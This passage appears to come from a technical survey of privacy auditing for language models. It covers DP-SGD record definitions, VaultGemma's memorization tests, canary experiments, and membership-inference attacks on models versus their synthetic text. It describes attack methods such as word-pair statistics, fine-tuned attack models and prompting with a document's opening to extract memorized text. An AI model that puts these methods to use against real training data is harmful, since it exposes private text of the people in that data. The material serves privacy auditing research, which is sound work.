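Two studies have attacked the same language model both directly and through its synthetic text, a comparison missing for images and tables, but both used models trained without DP. Audits of language models trained with DP-SGD have mostly attacked the model rather than its text. The results also depend on what counts as a record, which is less obvious for text than for an image or a table row.

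### What one record means in text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a passage is the sum of the negative log probabilities it assigned to the passage's tokens. DP-SGD clips one gradient for the whole passage. Developers often fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains much smaller matrices added to them. Only the gradients of these matrices need clipping and noise.

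In most work on language models, a record is one sequence of tokens, as *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) explains. To protect everything a person wrote, a developer can clip the combined gradient of all their text, or can limit the number of sequences per person and treat them as a group. If one sequence has a guarantee of (ε, δ), then k sequences together have a guarantee of

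kε and δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

An epsilon of 2 for one sequence becomes an epsilon of 20 for a person with ten sequences. Even a user-level guarantee, which covers all of a person's own text, does not protect copies of it in other people's text, such as an email that five colleagues quote in their replies.

### VaultGemma and its memorization test

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, pre-trained from scratch with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The developers used truncated Poisson sampling and an accountant designed for it, so the guarantee correctly accounts for amplification by subsampling. They published the model's weights, so there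 is no hidden generator that could amplify privacy further.

The developers split long documents across several protected sequences and packed short ones together. They also drew some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. By the group formula, a short document that appears in seven sequences has an epsilon of 14 and a delta of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. In Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that VaultGemma responds essentially as if it had never been trained on a fact found in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact found in many. They recommend user-level protection when a dataset clearly links text to users.

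To test for memorization, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, with an edit distance of up to 10 percent. They found no matches of either kind, whereas every earlier Gemma model in the comparison had memorized some text.

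Finding no matches in a million passages shows that fewer than about 3 in a million passages sampled this way are extractable, but it does not measure epsilon. An empirical epsilon requires error rates for texts both inside and outside the training data, and the test used only texts from inside. The test also detects only extreme memorization. If training raised the probability of a 50-token ending from 10⁻⁶⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰, an attacker who could read the probabilities might recognise that the text was in the training data, but the model would still almost certainly never write the ending.

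The measured rate of memorization also depends on which passages are tested. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7 percent for Llama 3.2 1B, both trained without DP. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8 percent.

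These completions do not contradict the guarantee, which weakens with every copy of a passage in the training data. Diwan and colleagues could not check how often each passage appeared there because they lacked access to the data. The comparison also does not show how much of the reduction comes from DP, since VaultGemma may complete fewer passages partly because it is a weaker model. It is about half the size of Gemma 2 2B and performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

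### Canaries in models trained with DP-SGD

Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, used one-run auditing on models fine-tuned with a guaranteed epsilon of 4. Each of their 1,000 canaries was a string of random tokens followed by one secret token. For 100 of the canaries, the attacker guessed whether each was in the training data, based on the final model's loss on the secret token. The attacker could query the model and read its probabilities, which Panda and colleagues call black-box access. An attacker who has only a file of synthetic text has much less access than this.

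The choice of secret token had a large effect. Developers commonly use random tokens, but a random token may also occur in the ordinary training text. Panda and colleagues instead added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and used them only in canaries. The model can learn to predict these tokens only from the canaries, so the canaries' influence is easier to detect. They also tried rare tokens and pairs of tokens that seldom occur together. The table shows the lower bounds, at 95 percent confidence, for GPT-2 small on restaurant descriptions (E2E) and conversations (PersonaChat).

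| Secret | E2E, LoRA | E2E, all parameters | PersonaChat, LoRA | PersonaChat, all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New token | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Unusual pair | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Rare token | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Random token | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

An epsilon of 1.24 corresponds to about 85 correct guesses out of 100. The audit could not have confirmed the guarantee of 4, because even 100 correct guesses would have certified an epsilon of only about 3.5. The results are still well below 3.5. Releasing only synthetic text cannot explain this gap, since the attacker could query the model. Hidden intermediate states might contribute, as might the limits of one-run auditing and the choice of canaries, whose gradients may not be the worst case.

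The audit also depended on training conditions that favour the attacker. Training used each canary about 100 times. When Panda and colleagues trained for only ten steps, using each canary about once, the lower bound fell to zero, although the guaranteed epsilon was still 4. The bound also fell to zero when the loss covered the random opening tokens as well as the secret. Pre-training normally uses a loss on every token, so auditing it this way could miss leakage that a better test would find.

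### The same model attacked through its text

In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on a fine-tuned model with attacks on its synthetic text. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on SST-2 (43,296 excerpts from film reviews) and AG News (120,000 news articles). They used a fixed prompt for each category, such as "This is a sentence with a positive sentiment:", to generate as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. None of the models was trained with DP.

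Each experiment used 1,000 canaries, each with a 50 percent chance of entering the training data. In the main comparison, each selected canary appeared 12 times. Some canaries were natural texts from the same source as the training data. Mistral generated the others at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. These generated canaries had a perplexity of 250, meaning the model's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 250 equally likely tokens.

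The attacker with access to the model compared the probability the model gave each canary with the average from four reference models, two of which had been trained on the canary. The attacker with only synthetic text made the same comparison using simple statistics of the text. The more successful attack estimated the canary's probability from counts of how often each word followed another. A less successful one measured the similarity between the canary and the 25 closest synthetic texts.

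| Dataset and canary | AUC, model | AUC, word pairs in synthetic text | AUC, string similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, natural | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 |
| SST-2, generated | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 |
| AG News, natural | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 |
| AG News, generated | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 |

In these attacks, the synthetic text clearly leaked membership, but far less than the model did. Meeus and colleagues estimated the difference by varying the number of copies of each canary in the training data. On SST-2, attacking the text with 16 copies worked about as well as attacking the model with two. They conclude that a canary would have to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

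### Why a memorized canary may leave little trace

A 50-token canary with a perplexity of 250 has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰. If training cuts its perplexity to 63, its probability rises by a factor of about 10³⁰, which an attacker with the model can measure directly. But the probability is still about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the canary will not appear in any synthetic dataset that a curator could produce. An attacker with only the synthetic text has to look for side effects, such as a slightly higher frequency of some of the canary's word pairs.

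Including a canary in the training data changes the synthetic text only slightly. For one set of 50-word canaries, each inserted 16 times, an average of 29.6 word pairs from a canary appeared in the synthetic text when the canary was in the training data, and 28.0 when it was not. Sequences of eight words from a canary almost never appeared in either case. Searching synthetic text for copied passages would therefore have missed most of the leakage that the word-pair attack found.

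Attacks on the model steadily improved as the canaries' perplexity rose. Attacks on the synthetic text improved at first but then declined, approaching an AUC of 0.5 for canaries that resembled random tokens. A prompt for film reviews rarely leads to a context where what the model learned from such a canary would affect its output.

Meeus and colleagues tried canaries with a natural opening and an unusual ending. The opening resembles text that the model often writes, so the ending is more likely to influence the output. On SST-2, a 30-word natural opening raised the AUC of the text attack from 0.673 to 0.760, with the overall perplexity unchanged. On AG News, the best opening raised it only from 0.692 to 0.716. With about 500 canaries on each side, that increase could be due to chance.

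The canaries easiest to detect through the model are often different from those easiest to detect through the text. The correlation between a canary's scores under the two attacks was only about 0.2. Using the canaries that work best against the model would therefore exaggerate the worst-case protection gained by hiding the model.

### A stronger attack on the text

Counting word pairs captures only a small part of what text can reveal. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a second language model on the synthetic text. This attack model can pick up weak influences spread across many documents. If it gives a canary a much higher probability than the original public model does, the attacker guesses that the canary was in the private training data.

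The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B without DP on about 466,000 Enron emails, with 3,000 canaries inserted and another 3,000 held out. They then generated 100,000 synthetic emails and trained the attack model on these. The table compares the two text attacks by estimated mu.

| Canary | Word pairs, 10 copies | Attack model, 10 copies | Attack model, 3 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real email | 0.23 | 1.45 | – |
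| Natural opening, generated ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 0.39 |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 0.36 |
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | – |

For canaries generated at temperature 2, the attack model detected 33 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent, while the attack based on word pairs detected 1.5 percent. Both attacks used the same synthetic emails, so the difference comes entirely from the quality of the attack. The attack model could also complete some canaries from their openings, although it was trained only on synthetic emails.

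The table may overstate the improvement. The word-pair attack here had no reference models. The original version by Meeus and colleagues did, and its AUCs correspond to a mu of about 0.4 to 0.9 if the scores are Gaussian. Mitchell and colleagues also report the highest mu over many thresholds and several stages of the attack model's training. Taking the highest value could give random guessing a mu of 0.1 or 0.2, but not 2.5.

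The published pseudocode passes the inserted canaries to the attack model's training step, but according to the text, the attack model trains on the synthetic data. If the code followed the pseudocode, the test would be invalid. The results fit the text better, because training directly on several copies of each canary for five epochs would probably have made detection almost perfect.

### How much of the drop comes from hiding the model

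Weak attacks caused a large part of the drop in earlier audits. With 10 copies of each canary, changing only the attack on the text raised mu from no more than about 0.3 to between 0.6 and 2.5. But an attacker with access to the model did much better, and perfectly identified the canaries generated at the highest temperatures. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that keeping the model private gave substantial protection in this setting. The gap could shrink further, since their attack used no reference models and only one synthetic dataset.

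Some of the gap must reflect real information loss, because the file of synthetic text is limited in size. An unusual canary can have a very different probability in two models without affecting any of the 100,000 emails they generate, and no attack can recover information that the emails do not contain. The drop on these canaries therefore most plausibly comes from both real information loss and imperfect attacks, but the experiments do not show how much each contributes.

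Unlike the amplification in Pierquin and colleagues' linear theory, this kind of protection may not hold if the curator releases unlimited synthetic text. If the curator samples directly from the model's probabilities, an unlimited file reveals the probability of every possible text under the curator's prompt, including the canary's probability, the main number that Meeus and colleagues' model attack uses. In practice the protection can be strong, because the attacker would need an impossibly large file to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰. Meeus and colleagues found that more synthetic text improved the word-pair attack, which is consistent with protection weakening as more text is released.

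The sampling method can also hide information permanently. Meeus and colleagues used top-p sampling, which draws each token only from the most likely candidates, up to a combined probability of 95 percent. If a canary contains a token outside that set, the model can never write the whole canary, so even an unlimited amount of synthetic text would not reveal its exact probability. The canary may still change the probabilities of other text, and that text can reveal the canary.

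### What changes when training is private

Neither comparison establishes privacy amplification for DP-SGD, because the models had no DP guarantee to amplify and many of the canaries appeared 10 or more times. Under a sequence-level guarantee, 10 copies count as 10 records. With three copies, the attack model's mu was already below 0.7 for every canary type that Mitchell and colleagues tested, and noise from DP-SGD would weaken the signal further.

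Mitchell and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model with DP-SGD, but attacked only the model, not its text. With a noise multiplier of 1/256 and one copy of each canary, the guarantee was a mu of about 13,000, which permits essentially perfect attacks. Yet only their generated canaries gave an empirical mu above 1.35, the level at which an attacker can detect 75 percent of members while wrongly flagging 25 percent of non-members. Measured leakage can therefore be thousands of times lower than the guarantee allows, even when the attacker has the model.

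Audits of private synthetic text appeared in 2026, but they do not fill this gap. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) tests Private Evolution, which repeatedly selects and varies texts from an existing model instead of training one privately. Practical attacks fell well short of the theoretical worst case, but datasets of random, high-entropy strings brought the empirical epsilon closer to the guarantee. The choice of data therefore matters for this method too, but the result is little evidence about DP-SGD. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) addresses membership inference from private text more directly. Low attack success on such text would not show amplification unless a matching attack on the model did better.

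### Prompts chosen by the attacker

Any protection from releasing only text also depends on who chooses the prompts. The random draws that select each word correspond to the seed, and the prompt is another input. In the text-only tests, the curator fixed the prompt and the attacker saw only the generated text. No theorem for language models matches Pierquin and colleagues' result on seeds chosen by the attacker, but letting the attacker choose the prompts raises the same problem.

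Suppose a private email begins with 50 unusual tokens. A model told to write an email will almost never produce that opening, so its synthetic emails are unlikely to show what it learned about the ending. An attacker who can enter the opening as a prompt can get the model to continue from there. Diwan and colleagues extracted text from VaultGemma in this way. If the service also returns token probabilities, the attacker can use the stronger attacks on models without seeing the parameters. A company that accepts prompts from customers should therefore rely on the model's own privacy guarantee rather than on results from text-only audits.
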